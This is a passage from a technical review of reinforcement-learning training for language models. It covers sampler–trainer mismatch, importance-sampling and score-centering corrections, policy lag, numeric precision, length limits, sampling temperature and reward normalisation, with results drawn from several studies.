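
Drift moves the trainer's probabilities towards the sampler's. If the sampler never changed, the drift would stop once the trainer also gave A a probability of 0.6. But the sampler receives the trainer's new weights and then adds its own bias again. If that bias is a constant shift in log-odds, the sampler will be at 0.69 by the time the trainer reaches 0.6, so the drift continues. A model can safely imitate answers written by an entirely different model because those answers stay fixed during training. In reinforcement learning the sampler keeps moving, so a much smaller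 difference can add up to a collapse.

Marek and Ryabinin checked this by slightly perturbing the sampler's weights. With rewards of 1 and 0, training on a fixed set of responses was stable, but training on responses from the continually updated sampler was less stable than with any other reward scheme they tried. GRPO's advantages average zero within each group, which made training more stable. This doesn't remove the drift, because the expected advantage is still positive halfway through a promising response and negative after a mistake, so training still pulls the model towards or away from the sampler at these points.

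### Two ways of getting the old probability

The ratio that GRPO clips has the old policy's probability in its denominator, and a training library can get this number in two ways. The trainer can recompute it with its own code, or the sampler can pass on the value it used when it picked the token:

ρ_recomputed = p_θ / p_old

ρ_passed-on = p_θ / q

Here p_θ is the trainer's probability under the current weights. Zhong and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B with GRPO on maths problems, using vLLM with both options, and compared the results with those from VeXact, for which the two ratios are equal.

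| Sampler and old probability | Training reward |
|---|---|
| VeXact | Stayed around 0.93 |
| vLLM, recomputed | Fell from 0.87 to about 0.40 in 650 steps, partly recovered, then dropped to almost zero after step 1,665 |
| vLLM, passed on | Sank to about 0.4 with no comparable spikes in the loss |

VeXact also remained stable with two more seeds and on a Llama model, so an unlucky seed is unlikely to explain the failures. The cause was in the software, so anyone who installed the same versions would have it too.

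When the trainer recomputes the probabilities of the sampled tokens, both numbers in the ratio come from the trainer, so at the first update on a batch the ratio is exactly 1 and the data look perfectly on-policy. The ratio omits the probabilities the sampling engine used to generate the tokens, so clipping can't account for them. Zhong and colleagues measured each token's contribution to the loss under the recomputed ratio and found a skew that depended on the sign of the advantage, with a larger shift for tokens in below-average responses.

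Passing on the sampler's value puts the right number in the denominator, but the trainer still computes its gradient from its own version of the probabilities. Zhong and colleagues suggest that some of the resulting changes improve the trainer's version without improving the sampler's output. To test this, they measured how token probabilities moved after each of the first ten updates on school maths problems. With vLLM, 17.3% moved in the direction opposite to the sign of their advantage. With VeXact none did, which is surprising because tokens in a batch share the same weights and their updates can interfere.

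Many teams monitor training by plotting the average divergence between the new and the old policy. Two common estimates are the averages of −log ρ and of ρ − 1 − log ρ over all tokens. With recomputed probabilities, both stayed nearly flat for the first 700 steps while the reward more than halved. Both rose visibly when the run used the probabilities passed on by the sampler. The recomputed ratio compares the trainer with itself, so it can't directly show the gap to the sampler. Averaging also hides a few extreme tokens, and positive and negative values cancel in the first estimate. The choice between recomputed and passed-on probabilities therefore affects both how a run fails and whether the usual plots show signs of trouble.

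### When the sampler's weights are out of date

The sampler and trainer also disagree when they hold different weights. Some responses take much longer than others, especially for agents, whose episodes can last from minutes to days. If the trainer waits for the slowest one, hardware sits idle. Asynchronous systems let the trainer continue, so it learns from responses written by an older version of the model. In ScaleRL, Khatri and colleagues let the trainer get up to eight steps ahead of the sampler. In the usual scheme, the sampler finishes a large batch before the trainer works through it. Continuous sampling reached a similar performance ceiling with much less compute.

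Li, Zhou and Lan (2026), in *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, separate the effect of old weights from that of different arithmetic. The trainer processes each response once more with the sampler's old weights, which gives p_old, and the total gap splits exactly:

log p_θ − log q = (log p_θ − log p_old) + (log p_old − log q) = ℓ_t + e_t

The policy lag ℓ_t comes from changes to the trainer's weights since the sampler last received a copy. VeXact removes the numerical discrepancy e_t between the sampling engine and the trainer.

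Li and colleagues trained small Qwen3 models for 40 steps on Countdown, a puzzle about combining given numbers to reach a target. They configured the runs to rule out other sources of disagreement, such as top-p truncation and retokenised text. One sampler stored its weights in an 8-bit format, which is faster but less precise. Its numerical discrepancy stayed near 0.02 per token throughout, about a 2% difference in probability. Another sampler kept the initial weights for all 40 steps, and its policy lag grew about a hundredfold.

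The lag grows partly because of its own effects. Write Δ_k for the total change in weights since the last copy, η for the learning rate, and g_k for the gradient that on-policy data would have given. The remaining bias in the update is roughly proportional to Δ_k, so

Δ_(k+1) ≈ Δ_k + η(g_k − M·Δ_k) = (I − ηM)·Δ_k + η·g_k

where the matrix M describes how a given change in weights biases the next update. In a direction where M has a negative eigenvalue −c, each step multiplies the existing error by 1 + ηc. With ηc = 0.1, for instance, an error would grow 45-fold in 40 steps. A fixed numerical discrepancy adds about the same bias at every step and has no such multiplier, at least in this model.

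If the loop is real, damage should depend on the learning rate multiplied by the number of steps, because that product determines how far the weights have moved. Li and colleagues halved the learning rate, and the new runs matched the old curves when plotted against this product. The three-seed study of collapse in asynchronous GRPO found a similar rule: training became unstable when the learning rate multiplied by the synchronisation interval exceeded a constant value.

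### Correcting the update

The standard correction is importance sampling, which multiplies each token's update by p/q, the trainer's probability divided by the sampler's. In the two-token example, A gets a weight of 0.5/0.6 = 0.83 and B a weight of 0.5/0.4 = 1.25. The average push is then 0.6 × 0.83 × 0.5 − 0.4 × 1.25 × 0.5 = 0, as it should be.

Rare tokens can get very large importance weights. If the sampler gave a token a probability of 0.001 and the trainer gives it 0.01, that token gets a weight of 10, and a few such tokens can dominate a batch. Truncated importance sampling therefore caps the weight, often at 2. The cap makes updates less noisy but brings back some of the bias.

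Score centering, the method of Marek and Ryabinin, subtracts the drift instead. In the example the drift is 0.1, so the push for A becomes 0.4 and the push for B becomes −0.6. The average push, 0.6 × 0.4 − 0.4 × 0.6, is again zero. The correction doesn't depend on which token the sampler picked, so a rare token can't make it very large. It needs the sampler's probabilities for more than the chosen token, but those of the 128 most probable tokens are enough in practice. Unlike full importance sampling, score centering still measures the link between tokens and rewards under the sampler's distribution, which becomes a weakness when the weights are far apart.

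To judge such corrections, Li and colleagues trained several models on-policy with the same recipe and measured the average divergence between the next-token distributions of independent pairs. They call this average the noise floor and report every corrected model's divergence from on-policy training as a multiple of it. A value near 1 means that the corrected run differs from an on-policy run about as much as a second on-policy run would. The noise floor is a rough unit, since it comes from three runs per configuration, and some corrected models score below 1.

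The table gives their results for the smallest model (0.6 billion parameters) after 40 steps. On-policy training raised accuracy from 8.2% to 46.5%.

| Correction | 8-bit sampler: multiple of noise floor | Accuracy | Sampler with old weights: multiple of noise floor | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.7 | 26.4% | 345 | 0.2% |
| Truncated importance sampling | 0.7 | 43.2% | 4.5 | 20.9% |
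| Score centering | 0.8 | 46.5% | 31.7 | 12.2% |
| Both | 1.1 | 46.0% | 2.1 | 32.0% |
| PPO clip, recomputed before each batch | 14.3 | 26.2% | 699 | 0.0% |

For the 8-bit sampler, either score centering or importance sampling is enough. For the sampler with old weights, score centering does much worse than importance sampling, and even combining them leaves the result 14 points below on-policy training. A team that tested its correction on only one kind of mismatch could easily choose the wrong correction for the other kind.

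Marek and Ryabinin found that PPO worked with old weights, but in the table it fails completely. Li and colleagues attribute the failure to the old probability in the denominator of PPO's ratio. Their runs recomputed this probability with the trainer's latest weights before each batch, so the ratio left out the lag accumulated up to that point and the clip couldn't limit its effect. If the denominator uses the sampler's old weights, the ratio includes that lag and the clip can limit it. A paper would describe either version as "PPO with clipping at 0.2".

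Importance sampling stops working once a few tokens carry most of the weight. The effective sample size measures this, as a fraction of the batch:

ESS = 1 / E_q[ρ²], with ρ = exp(ℓ_t)

If all ratios are 1, the effective sample size is 1. If one token in a hundred has a ratio of 11 and the rest have 0.9, the average ratio is still 1, but the effective sample size falls to one half. On the 1.7-billion-parameter model, the effective sample size dropped below one half at step 11, the same step at which the run with importance sampling began to move away from the noise floor. By step 30, that run was at 152 times the floor. This evidence comes from one model on one kind of puzzle, so one half is a useful alarm level but not an established constant.

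Li and colleagues turned the threshold into a rule. Their method centres the numerical discrepancy, clips the lag against the sampler's old weights, and sends the sampler new weights when the effective sample size falls below one half. On the 1.7-billion-parameter model, it sent new weights once in 40 steps and reached 51.9% accuracy, against 57.6% for on-policy training. Without that update, two of three runs fell below their starting accuracy. The average divergence again failed to reveal the collapse. It stayed at the noise floor because it was calculated on text from the initial model, and the damage was in text that only the new model would write.

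The method is also slow in its current form, taking 113 seconds per step compared with 50 for on-policy training. On-policy training copies the weights after every step, but this took only 1.2 seconds, so there is no reason to let the sampler fall so far behind for a model this small. The results matter more for large systems with long responses, where waiting wastes more time.

Training on old responses isn't always harmful. In *How Off-Policy Can GRPO Be?*, Tian, Xie and Wei (2026) made 1,024 updates on one set of responses, where 4 is typical. With the usual clip, accuracy settled at a lower level because more and more tokens fell outside the allowed range. With a much wider range, the model learned quickly but later collapsed. They traced the collapse to below-average responses containing a token that the current policy had made extremely improbable. Ignoring those tokens didn't help,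 but ignoring the tokens after them did. Once the policy had become very unlikely to produce the beginning of a response, further updates on the rest of it did damage that checking each token separately couldn't catch.

Their final method drops such responses entirely. It matched or beat standard GRPO on four of five models and cut training time by a factor of about 1.5. This is still compatible with the account of Li and colleagues, in which the distance the weights have moved matters rather than the number of updates alone.

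A model can also move far from on-policy training without losing accuracy. Li and colleagues repeated the old-weights experiment on a model with 8 billion parameters. The model trained with score centering ended up 89 times the noise floor away from on-policy training, compared with 2.9 times for the one trained with importance sampling and centering. The two models' accuracies were 51.4% and 51.8%, though each figure comes from a single run.

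### Making the two programs agree

Other remedies reduce the gap itself. Matching every operation, as VeXact does, removes the numerical part of the gap completely, but it takes a lot of engineering and is somewhat slower. Less demanding fixes target the places where rounding does the most harm.

One remedy is to switch both the sampling engine and the trainer from bfloat16 to FP16, another 16-bit format that uses more of its bits for precision and fewer for range. Just above 256, FP16 numbers are 0.25 apart, compared with 2 for bfloat16. Very large or very small values no longer fit, so the software has to rescale the loss. According to Marek and Ryabinin, the switch greatly reduces the mismatch without eliminating it. It is less clear whether the switch improves the trained model. In *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained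 three mixture-of-experts models with three seeds per method. On the smallest, average accuracy over five maths benchmarks was 31.02% with FP16 and 30.99% with no correction. On the other two, FP16 was ahead by about a quarter of a percentage point, less than the spread between seeds.

Another fix uses 32-bit numbers only in the output layer, which turns the model's internal state into a score for every possible token. Rounding errors there pass straight into the probabilities. This change raised the ceiling of an early version of ScaleRL from 0.52 to 0.61. When Khatri and colleagues later removed it from the finished recipe, the 8-billion-parameter dense model, which uses all its weights for every token, did almost as well. The finished recipe had a different loss, based on truncated importance sampling, which probably dealt with much of the same problem. The fix did help a larger mixture-of-experts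 model trained with the full recipe. Its value depends on the model and the rest of the recipe, so a team that tested it in only one setting could report a large gain or almost none.

In each layer of a mixture-of-experts model, a small network called a router picks a few experts for every token, and a tiny rounding difference can change which ones it picks. In a model with 24 such layers, Yu and colleagues found that the sampler and trainer picked different experts in 3.7 layers per token on average, and agreed in all 24 for only 8% of tokens. The log-probabilities that the sampler and trainer gave to the most likely next tokens differed by more than 0.5 in 9.9% of cases, compared with 0.003% for a dense model. This helps explain why the 30-billion-parameter model in the VeXact study was so vulnerable.

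Expert-routing replay records the sampler's choice of experts and makes the trainer use the same ones. Yu and colleagues did not test replay, but they found that even for tokens where the sampler and trainer had picked the same experts in every layer, 4.5% of the differences exceeded 0.5. Some of these may come from mismatched expert choices for earlier tokens, which replay would also prevent, so the figure doesn't show how much disagreement would remain with replay.

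Recent systems combine several of these fixes. The report on *Avalon-M1* (2026) describes a set-up in which training and sampling share one engine and one set of weights, both compute the output layer in 32 bits, and the trainer replays the sampler's expert choices. Some policy lag remains because the weights can change partway through a response. The set-up has an optional limit on this lag, but the run used no constraint on off-policy data.

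### How often the mismatch matters

Not every run with a mismatch collapses. Yu and colleagues trained the same 30-billion-parameter model as Zhong and colleagues, and without any correction it rose from 67.8% to 68.3%. Their runs lasted only 87 steps and responses were limited to 1,024 tokens, whereas in the VeXact study the limit was 20,480 tokens and the decline began after step 280. The two results can both be right if the damage takes time to build up. Marek and Ryabinin had difficulty finding realistic mismatches severe enough to separate the best corrections within a few GPU-hours. With a mildly imprecise sampler, their uncorrected run was stable for 800 steps and did as well as the corrected ones.

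Studies agree less on whether the numerical part stays fixed. Li and colleagues observed it for 40 steps, on responses of up to 377 tokens. In *Beyond Precision*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model for longer, and its mismatch rose together with the size of its gradients until accuracy collapsed around step 300. When they cut the learning rate to a tenth, the mismatch stayed low for much longer. They suspect that unstable training moves the weights into regions where rounding errors have larger effects, which would make the mismatch partly a symptom of instability as well as a cause.

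Some of that growth could come from how they measured it. The measure adds up the gaps over a whole response, and responses grew from about 1,000 tokens to between 3,000 and 4,000 around step 100. Longer responses would raise the total even if the gap per token stayed the same. They also make the problem itself worse, since Zhang and colleagues prove that the gradient error is at most proportional to the square of the response length. They halve the learning rate repeatedly after such a surge in length, which stabilised training on both models they tried.

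Yu and colleagues found that the maximum gap between the sampling engine and the trainer grew in runs that used a correction and learned well, and stayed smaller in uncorrected runs, which learned less. As a policy becomes more confident, the gap can widen on a few tokens without harming the policy's accuracy. A growing maximum gap is therefore weak evidence of trouble on its own.

The corrections also make runs differ. Most of the methods Zhang and colleagues tried merely delayed the collapse, and only per-token truncated importance sampling prevented it. Zhong and colleagues came closest to VeXact by combining that method with a second rule, which rejects a whole response if its accumulated gap is too large. But when Yu and colleagues applied a similar rule, which limits the product of all ratios in a response, it discarded 95% of the responses. Zhong and colleagues could tune their thresholds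 against VeXact, but a team without such a reference has to guess at them.

A poorly chosen cap can do more harm than the mismatch. On the smallest model of Yu and colleagues, truncated importance sampling with a cap of 2 scored 31.4%, and with a cap of 1.13 it scored 8.9%, far below the untrained model's 28.9%. They explain this with an exact formula for the ratio:

p/q = p + (1 − p)·exp(d)

where d is the difference between the log-odds that trainer and sampler give to the token. With d = 1, a token to which the trainer gives a probability of 0.5 has a ratio of 1.86, while a token at 0.99 has a ratio of 1.02. A fixed cap therefore falls mostly on tokens the model is unsure about. Yu and colleagues make the cap depend on confidence instead, as 1 + 2.3·(1 − p) with a small floor for near-certain tokens, and this scored 34.8%.

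The choice of correction may also change how much results vary between seeds. Across three seeds, the standard deviation was 0.2 points without correction, 0.3 with the confidence-dependent cap, 2.5 with the cap of 2, and 9.2 with the cap of 1.13. Three seeds give only a rough estimate, but a difference this large is unlikely to be due to chance. A team that saw only the runs with the lowest cap might well have blamed the seeds for variation that the cap caused.

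## Sampling settings and length limits

A limit on response length can change which of two runs looks better. In the standard ScaleRL recipe, Khatri and colleagues let the model write about 14,000 tokens per problem, 12,000 for reasoning and 2,000 for the solution. When they trained the same model with a limit of 32,000 tokens, the fitted ceiling rose from 0.610 to 0.645, but the compute needed to make half the run's gains rose from 2,542 to 11,272 GPU-hours.

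The table puts these values into the ScaleRL curve formula, assuming that both runs start from a pass rate of 0.30.

| GPU-hours | 14,000-token budget | 32,000-token budget |
|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 0.52 | 0.34 |
| 16,000 | 0.60 | 0.53 |
| 50,000 | 0.61 | 0.63 |
| 100,000 | 0.61 | 0.64 |

The curves cross at about 35,000 GPU-hours, or between 28,000 and 40,000 if the starting pass rate was between 0.4 and 0.2. Most of the long ScaleRL comparisons stopped at 16,000, where the short budget is still clearly ahead. When Khatri and colleagues extended the long-budget run, it overtook the short-budget run on both held-out problems and AIME 2024. The gap between the ceilings is larger than the ±0.02 margin, though only the short budget was run more than once.

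Some of the higher ceiling may come from extra room at test time rather than better training. If the validation tests used the same token budget as training, a model with 32,000 tokens could finish a solution that needs 20,000, which would raise the score even without better training. *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* (2025), the report on a 7-billion-parameter maths and coding model, gives an idea of the size of this effect. Doubling the test-time limit from 32,000 to 64,000 tokens raised one trained model's AIME 2024 score from 70.2% to 72.4%.

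### What an unfinished answer earns

A response that hits the limit usually contains no final answer, so the verifier marks it wrong however good the reasoning was. Suppose four of eight responses would reach the right answer, but two of them need 18,000 tokens and the limit is 14,000. The two that finish get an advantage of +1.7. The other six, including the two that were cut off, get −0.6, so the update makes every token of those two responses' sound reasoning less likely. Gupta and Joshi describe this penalty as a form of reward noise. It falls on long solutions, and so probably more often on hard problems, which means the noise isn't random.

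One remedy is to mask unfinished responses by setting their advantage to zero. DAPO, a widely used variant of GRPO, popularised this after its developers found that it stabilised training with a 16,000-token limit. Implementations can differ in whether masked responses count towards the group average. In the formula that *Breaking Training Bottlenecks* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives for its coding models, a masked response still counts as a failure in the average, so the finished responses in the example keep their advantages of +1.7 and −0.6. If the software removed masked responses before computing the average, two of the remaining six would be correct and the advantages would be +1.4 and −0.7.

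ScaleRL instead forces an early answer. At a random point between 10,000 and 12,000 tokens, the software inserts a sentence saying that time is up, and the model has to answer with what it has worked out so far. Khatri and colleagues compared this with a gradual length penalty, which they added to the reward of correct responses only:

R_length = clip( (L_max − L) / L_cache − 1, −1, 0 )

L is the response's length, L_max is 14,000 tokens and L_cache is 2,000. Responses of up to 12,000 tokens receive no penalty. A correct response of 13,000 tokens loses 0.5 of its reward of 1, and one of 14,000 loses all of it. Switching from interruptions to this penalty brought no improvement, and the difference between the ceilings was within the margin of error.

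Whether masking helps depends on the length limit. The AceReason team trained in four stages with rising limits and compared masking with penalising at each stage, starting both versions from the same model. At 8,000 tokens, where about 30% of responses initially exceeded the limit, masking helped noticeably. The benefit shrank at 16,000 and had almost disappeared at 24,000. At 32,000, penalising scored higher than masking, with 71.4% against 70.2% on AIME 2024 and 48.0% against 45.1% on the coding benchmark LiveCodeBench v6. The AIME difference could easily be noise, since each score has a standard deviation of about 0.7 points from testing alone. The coding difference is larger, but it too comes from one training run per method. The team attributes penalising's advantage to the penalty teaching the model to be concise, which is useful once the limit no longer cuts off many good solutions.

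Earlier projects reached different conclusions. Skywork-OR1 found no clear benefit from masking at 8,000 tokens, and DeepCoder suggested that masking helps a model use longer limits at test time. But in the AceReason tests, the penalised model remained ahead even with 64,000 tokens.

Masking all unfinished responses also removes the incentive to finish. Li, Huang and colleagues found that it made responses grow quickly, while accuracy peaked early and then dropped. They instead masked a random share of the responses that reached the limit, excluding any that the verifier had judged incorrect or that ended in repeated text. This was more stable than masking all unfinished responses or none. They call their main baseline DAPO but describe it as GRPO without the KL penalty and with a higher clipping limit, so it may not include DAPO's masking.

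Unfinished responses are also a warning sign. In the ScaleRL experiments with batches of 768 responses, training usually became unstable once 10–15% of responses hit the length limit, and performance didn't recover without intervention. In stable runs the share stayed below 5% for most of training. With a batch of 2,048, training remained stable at about 7%, probably because enough finished responses remained. The AceReason run survived 30% in its first stage, with masking, so the share that causes trouble depends on the recipe. Unfinished responses may also be a result of instability, since a model that is already failing may start to ramble. In Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025), *Scaling Up RL*, responses suddenly became longer late in one run because the model repeated its answer and didn't stop.

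### Starting with a short limit

Starting with a short length limit can help later training even if it lowers the model's test score at first. The AceReason model's score on AIME 2025 fell from 48.4% to 44.6% during the stage with an 8,000-token limit, then rose to 56.7% in the next stage, which had a 16,000-token limit. Training that skipped the 8,000-token stage levelled off at 51.8%.

Li, Huang and colleagues report nearly the opposite for coding. A tight length limit early in training made responses shorter and less varied, and raising the limit later did not fully reverse this. The damage was greater when the limit was tighter or stayed in place longer.

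The starting models may explain the disagreement. The AceReason model had been trained on long solutions from a much larger model, and its responses averaged over 5,000 tokens. The first stage cut that to about 4,000, probably by removing padding. The coding models were from the Qwen3 family, whose responses tend to grow during training, so a tight limit could have blocked growth they needed. The AceReason team also masked unfinished responses in the short stage, which the coding experiments may not have done. Liu and colleagues trained for most of their project with a limit of about 8,000 tokens. When they doubled it, their model adapted quickly but improved only slightly on hard maths.

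### Temperature, top-p and top-k

The model scores every possible next token. Software divides the scores by the temperature T and converts them to probabilities, so a token with probability p at T = 1 gets a probability proportional to p^(1/T). Temperatures below 1 make the most probable token more likely, and temperatures above 1 make it less likely. Top-k sampling keeps only the k most probable tokens. Top-p sampling keeps the smallest set of most probable tokens whose probabilities add up to at least a chosen threshold. Both then rescale the remaining probabilities to sum to 1.

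Suppose there are three possible tokens, with probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 at T = 1.

| Setting | Token A | Token B | Token C | Chance that C appears in a group of eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T = 0.6 | 0.73 | 0.23 | 0.04 | 26% |
| T = 1 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 57% |
| T = 1.2 | 0.56 | 0.31 | 0.13 | 66% |
| T = 1 with top-p 0.8 or top-k 2 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0 | 0% |

If only C leads to a correct solution, the last column is also roughly the chance that the model learns anything from the group. With top-p or top-k, the model can't sample the solution at all unless training on other problems makes C more probable.

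More generally, if a response succeeds with probability s, a group of G responses contains both successes and failures with probability

1 − s^G − (1 − s)^G

For G = 8, this is 99% when s is 0.5 and 34% when s is 0.05 or 0.95. Temperature therefore matters most for prompts that the model almost always solves or almost always fails. ScaleRL drops groups with identical rewards from the batch, and DAPO replaces them with new prompts, so the number of useful responses per step also differs between recipes.

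Higher temperatures also cause more mistakes. If each token has a 0.1% chance of ruining the solution, a 1,000-token response has a 37% chance of avoiding such a mistake. If the chance per token is 0.3%, that falls to 5%.

### Experiments with training temperature

The AceReason team varied only the sampling temperature during the 16,000-token stage and then tested every model at temperature 0.6.

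| Training temperature | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | LiveCodeBench v5 | LiveCodeBench v6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 62.0% | 48.4% | 48.8% | 43.8% |
| 0.6 | 64.6% | 52.4% | 50.1% | 45.6% |
| 0.85 | 67.6% | 56.8% | 52.1% | 47.1% |
| 1.0 | 65.3% | 56.7% | 51.6% | 45.7% |

Training at the lowest temperature, 0.6, gave the worst results on all four tests, although 0.6 is the best setting for using the finished model. With only one run each, it is less clear whether 0.85 or 1.0 is better for training. The team also tracked entropy, which measures how evenly a model spreads its probability over possible tokens. Entropy stayed below 0.2 at a temperature of 0.6, rose from 0.26 to 0.38 at 0.85, and fell from about 0.4 to 0.22 at 1.0. The team recommends a temperature that keeps entropy around 0.3.

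Liu and colleagues compared temperatures of 0.6 and 1.2 on a 1.5-billion-parameter model. Early in training, both the reward and the AIME 2024 score fell significantly at 0.6. At 1.2, the reward started lower but kept rising and overtook the reward at 0.6. The higher temperature also did better when they repeated the comparison late in training. However, it only delayed the decline in entropy, and they warn that the result may not carry over to other models.

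Li, Huang and colleagues found that Qwen3 models trained stably even at a sampling temperature of 1.8, while a temperature of 0.6 could cause training to fail. They measured diversity as the share of four-token sequences that are unique across eight responses. Runs at different temperatures converged to similar diversity, but if a run started below that level, its diversity kept falling and training failed. The best schedule began at a low temperature and later switched to a higher one.

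The same temperature can be too high for one model and harmless for another, because models differ in how concentrated their probabilities are to begin with. Copying "temperature 1.0" from a paper may not reproduce the paper's amount of exploration. Entropy is a better guide to exploration, but it doesn't reliably predict success. Two ScaleRL runs with batch sizes of 768 and 2,048 had nearly identical entropy at each step, yet the larger batch gave much better results on other tests.

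Raising the temperature on its own often helps little. *TGRL* (2026) reports that doing so improved average accuracy by only 0.5% for a 14-billion-parameter model and 1.1% for a 32-billion-parameter model. Mixing temperatures within a group raised the averages from 67.0% to 68.2% and from 66.2% to 67.8%, respectively. *Expert-Space Exploration in MoE Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found no consistent gain from making token choices more random in a mixture-of-experts model, but found that randomising which experts process a token worked better.

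*Temperature as a Meta-Policy* (2026) suggests one reason why fixed temperatures fall short. It reports GRPO training at temperatures of 0.9, 1.2 and 1.5, and calculates the temperature at which each response would have been most probable. Good and bad responses clustered around different values, and the fixed temperature generally matched neither. *Sharpening Tax in Post-Training* (Oh, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) adjusts the temperature for each prompt between 0.67 and 1.5, raising it where the policy keeps failing. On the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, PPO with a fixed temperature got worse on validation problems after step 150, while the adaptive version improved until step 200. Success on the training problems was almost the same for both, so the training curve would not have shown the difference.

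### Logged and drawn probabilities

Sampling settings can also cause the trainer to receive the wrong probabilities. With top-p at 0.8, the engine in the three-token example draws A with probability 0.67, but it may log the model's original 0.60. Li, Zhou and Lan list this among the causes of training-inference mismatch that better arithmetic can't fix, and say the engine has to report the distribution it drew from.

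If the trainer also computes 0.60, the logged ratio is 1 instead of the correct 0.60/0.67 = 0.9. The result is drift, as in the earlier example with two equally good tokens. If all three tokens here are equally good and every response earns a reward of 1, with no baseline, the average push on each token's score is the engine's probability minus the trainer's:

A: 0.67 − 0.60 = +0.07

B: 0.33 − 0.30 = +0.03

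C: 0 − 0.10 = −0.10

Training pushes C down even though no response used it. Correct logging reveals the mismatch, but importance sampling still can't remove the push, because there are no samples of C to weight more heavily. The weight of 0.9 only shrinks the push to −0.09. Score centering would remove it, but can't show whether C works.

Temperature raises the same problem. At T = 0.6, the engine draws C with probability 0.037. If it logs the unadjusted probability of 0.10, the logged value is too high by a factor of 2.7, far more than a typical rounding gap. Li, Huang and colleagues avoid this by using the training temperature in both the numerator and denominator of the ratio. A paper can easily omit whether the engine logs adjusted or original probabilities, and two runs that differ only in this will have the same temperature and top-p in their configuration files.

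### Prompt templates and group size

The prompt template specifies where the model should put its answer, and the verifier may check only there. Liu and colleagues used logic and maths puzzles whose prompts required the answer between special tags. Their starting model kept putting answers in the LaTeX box usual in maths, so it scored badly even on simple arithmetic. After training, it was highly accurate on these easy tasks. Some of its 54.8% gain on puzzles therefore came from better formatting. With a template that required a box, the starting score would presumably have been higher and the improvement smaller. This evidence comes from one model, without a controlled comparison of templates.

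Group size mattered little in ScaleRL when the total batch stayed the same. With 8, 16, 24 and 32 responses per prompt, the ceilings were 0.585, 0.610, 0.590 and 0.595. The largest difference slightly exceeds the margin of error, but the ceilings show no trend with group size. A batch of 768 responses can cover 96 prompts with 8 responses each or 24 prompts with 32 each. At a success rate of 5%, either split yields about 38 correct responses on average. A larger group is more likely to include a success, but the batch then contains fewer groups.

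Increasing the group size without reducing the number of prompts also enlarges the batch. Raising the batch size from 768 to 2,048 responses lifted the ScaleRL ceiling from 0.610 to 0.645, the same gain as from the longer token budget, and moved the midpoint from 2,542 to 10,909 GPU-hours.

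## Reward scaling and normalisation

Suppose a model writes eight answers to a maths problem and only one is correct. The rewards are one 1 and seven 0s, with a mean of 0.125 and a standard deviation of 0.354. GRPO subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation, so the correct answer gets an advantage of +2.47 and each wrong one gets −0.35. If seven answers are correct instead, each gets +0.35 and the wrong one gets −2.47. A correct answer that the verifier wrongly rejects would also get −2.47 if the other seven were marked correct. The same would happen to an answer whose reward code crashed, if the library scores such errors as zero, as Verifiers does.

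These figures use the sample standard deviation, which divides the sum of squares by G − 1. Earlier examples divided by G, which would give +2.65 instead of +2.47. If a paper says only "std", readers can't tell which divisor was used. Dividing by G instead of G − 1 increases the magnitude of every advantage by 7% in groups of eight and by 41% in groups of two.

The size of the reward makes no difference to these advantages. For any positive a and any b,

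(a·r_i + b − mean(a·r + b)) / std(a·r + b) = (r_i − mean(r)) / std(r)

so rewards of 10 and 0, or of 1 and −1, have the same effect as 1 and 0. Some variants of GRPO skip the division. The correct answer in the first example then has an advantage of +0.875, and paying 10 instead of 1 raises it to +8.75.

### What the optimiser does with a larger reward

An advantage ten times as large doesn't make the model learn ten times as fast, because most language model training uses the optimiser Adam or a close variant. Adam changes each weight by

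step = η · m / (√v + δ)

where η is the learning rate, m is a running average of the weight's recent gradients, v is a running average of their squares, and δ is a tiny constant. Multiplying all rewards by ten multiplies both m and √v by ten, so the step stays almost the same.

The constant δ, which is commonly set to 10^−8 by default, matters only for very small gradients. If √v for some weight is also 10^−8, the step is 50% of what it would be without δ, and multiplying the rewards by ten raises that to 91%. Khatri and colleagues set δ to 10^−15 in ScaleRL to avoid this kind of problem.

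Adam cancels only a constant factor in the scale of the advantages. Its averages cover many steps, so a sudden change in that scale still changes the size of the updates. It also works on the gradient of the whole batch, so it can't correct an imbalance between the prompts in that batch.

Gradient clipping can also make reward scaling change how much each batch counts relative to the others. Many recipes shrink any gradient whose overall length exceeds a limit, often 1. Suppose two batches produce gradients of length 0.3 and 0.05. Multiplying the rewards by ten would make these 3 and 0.5, and clipping would then cut the 3 to 1, so the first batch would count twice as much as the second instead of six times as much.

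Reward size matters most when there is a KL penalty. Write g for the gradient from the rewards and k for the gradient from the penalty. Without normalisation, tenfold rewards give

10·g − β·k = 10·(g − (β/10)·k)

If rewards are multiplied by 10 and β stays fixed, Adam largely cancels the increase in gradient size, so the run behaves as if the KL penalty were a tenth as strong. A β of 0.04 with rewards of 10 and 0 therefore acts like a β of 0.004 with rewards of 1 and 0. Dividing advantages by the group's standard deviation removes this dependence on reward scale, but turning the division on or off also changes the balance between the reward and the KL penalty. With rewards of 1 and 0, the division makes the advantages 2.8 times as large in a group with one correct answer out of eight, and 1.9 times as large in a group with four correct. An experiment that compares the two versions at the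 same nonzero β therefore also compares two effective strengths of KL penalty.

### Small bonuses and missing signals

Dividing by the standard deviation also enlarges rewards that a designer made small on purpose. Suppose the reward code adds 0.1 for correct formatting, all eight answers to a problem are wrong, and four of them earn the bonus. Those four get advantages of +0.94 and the other four get −0.94, the same as if four of the eight had solved the problem. With ε at 10^−6 in GRPO's denominator, cutting the bonus to 0.00001 still leaves advantages of ±0.79.

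The bonus has much less influence once the group contains a correct answer. With one correct, unformatted answer and four formatted wrong ones, the advantage gap between formatted and unformatted wrong answers falls from 1.87 to 0.30. The bonus therefore counts about six times as much on problems the model can't solve, which may help it learn exploits on hard prompts.

Wang (2026), in *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, describes a bonus of this kind that ruined whole runs. Wang trained agents in ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks, with a reward of 10 for success and 0 for failure. At each step the agent also predicted a few features of its next observation, such as its location, and a rule scored the prediction Φ between 0 and 1. The bonus was

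r_t = λ(Φ_t − Φ_(t−1)), with λ = 0.1

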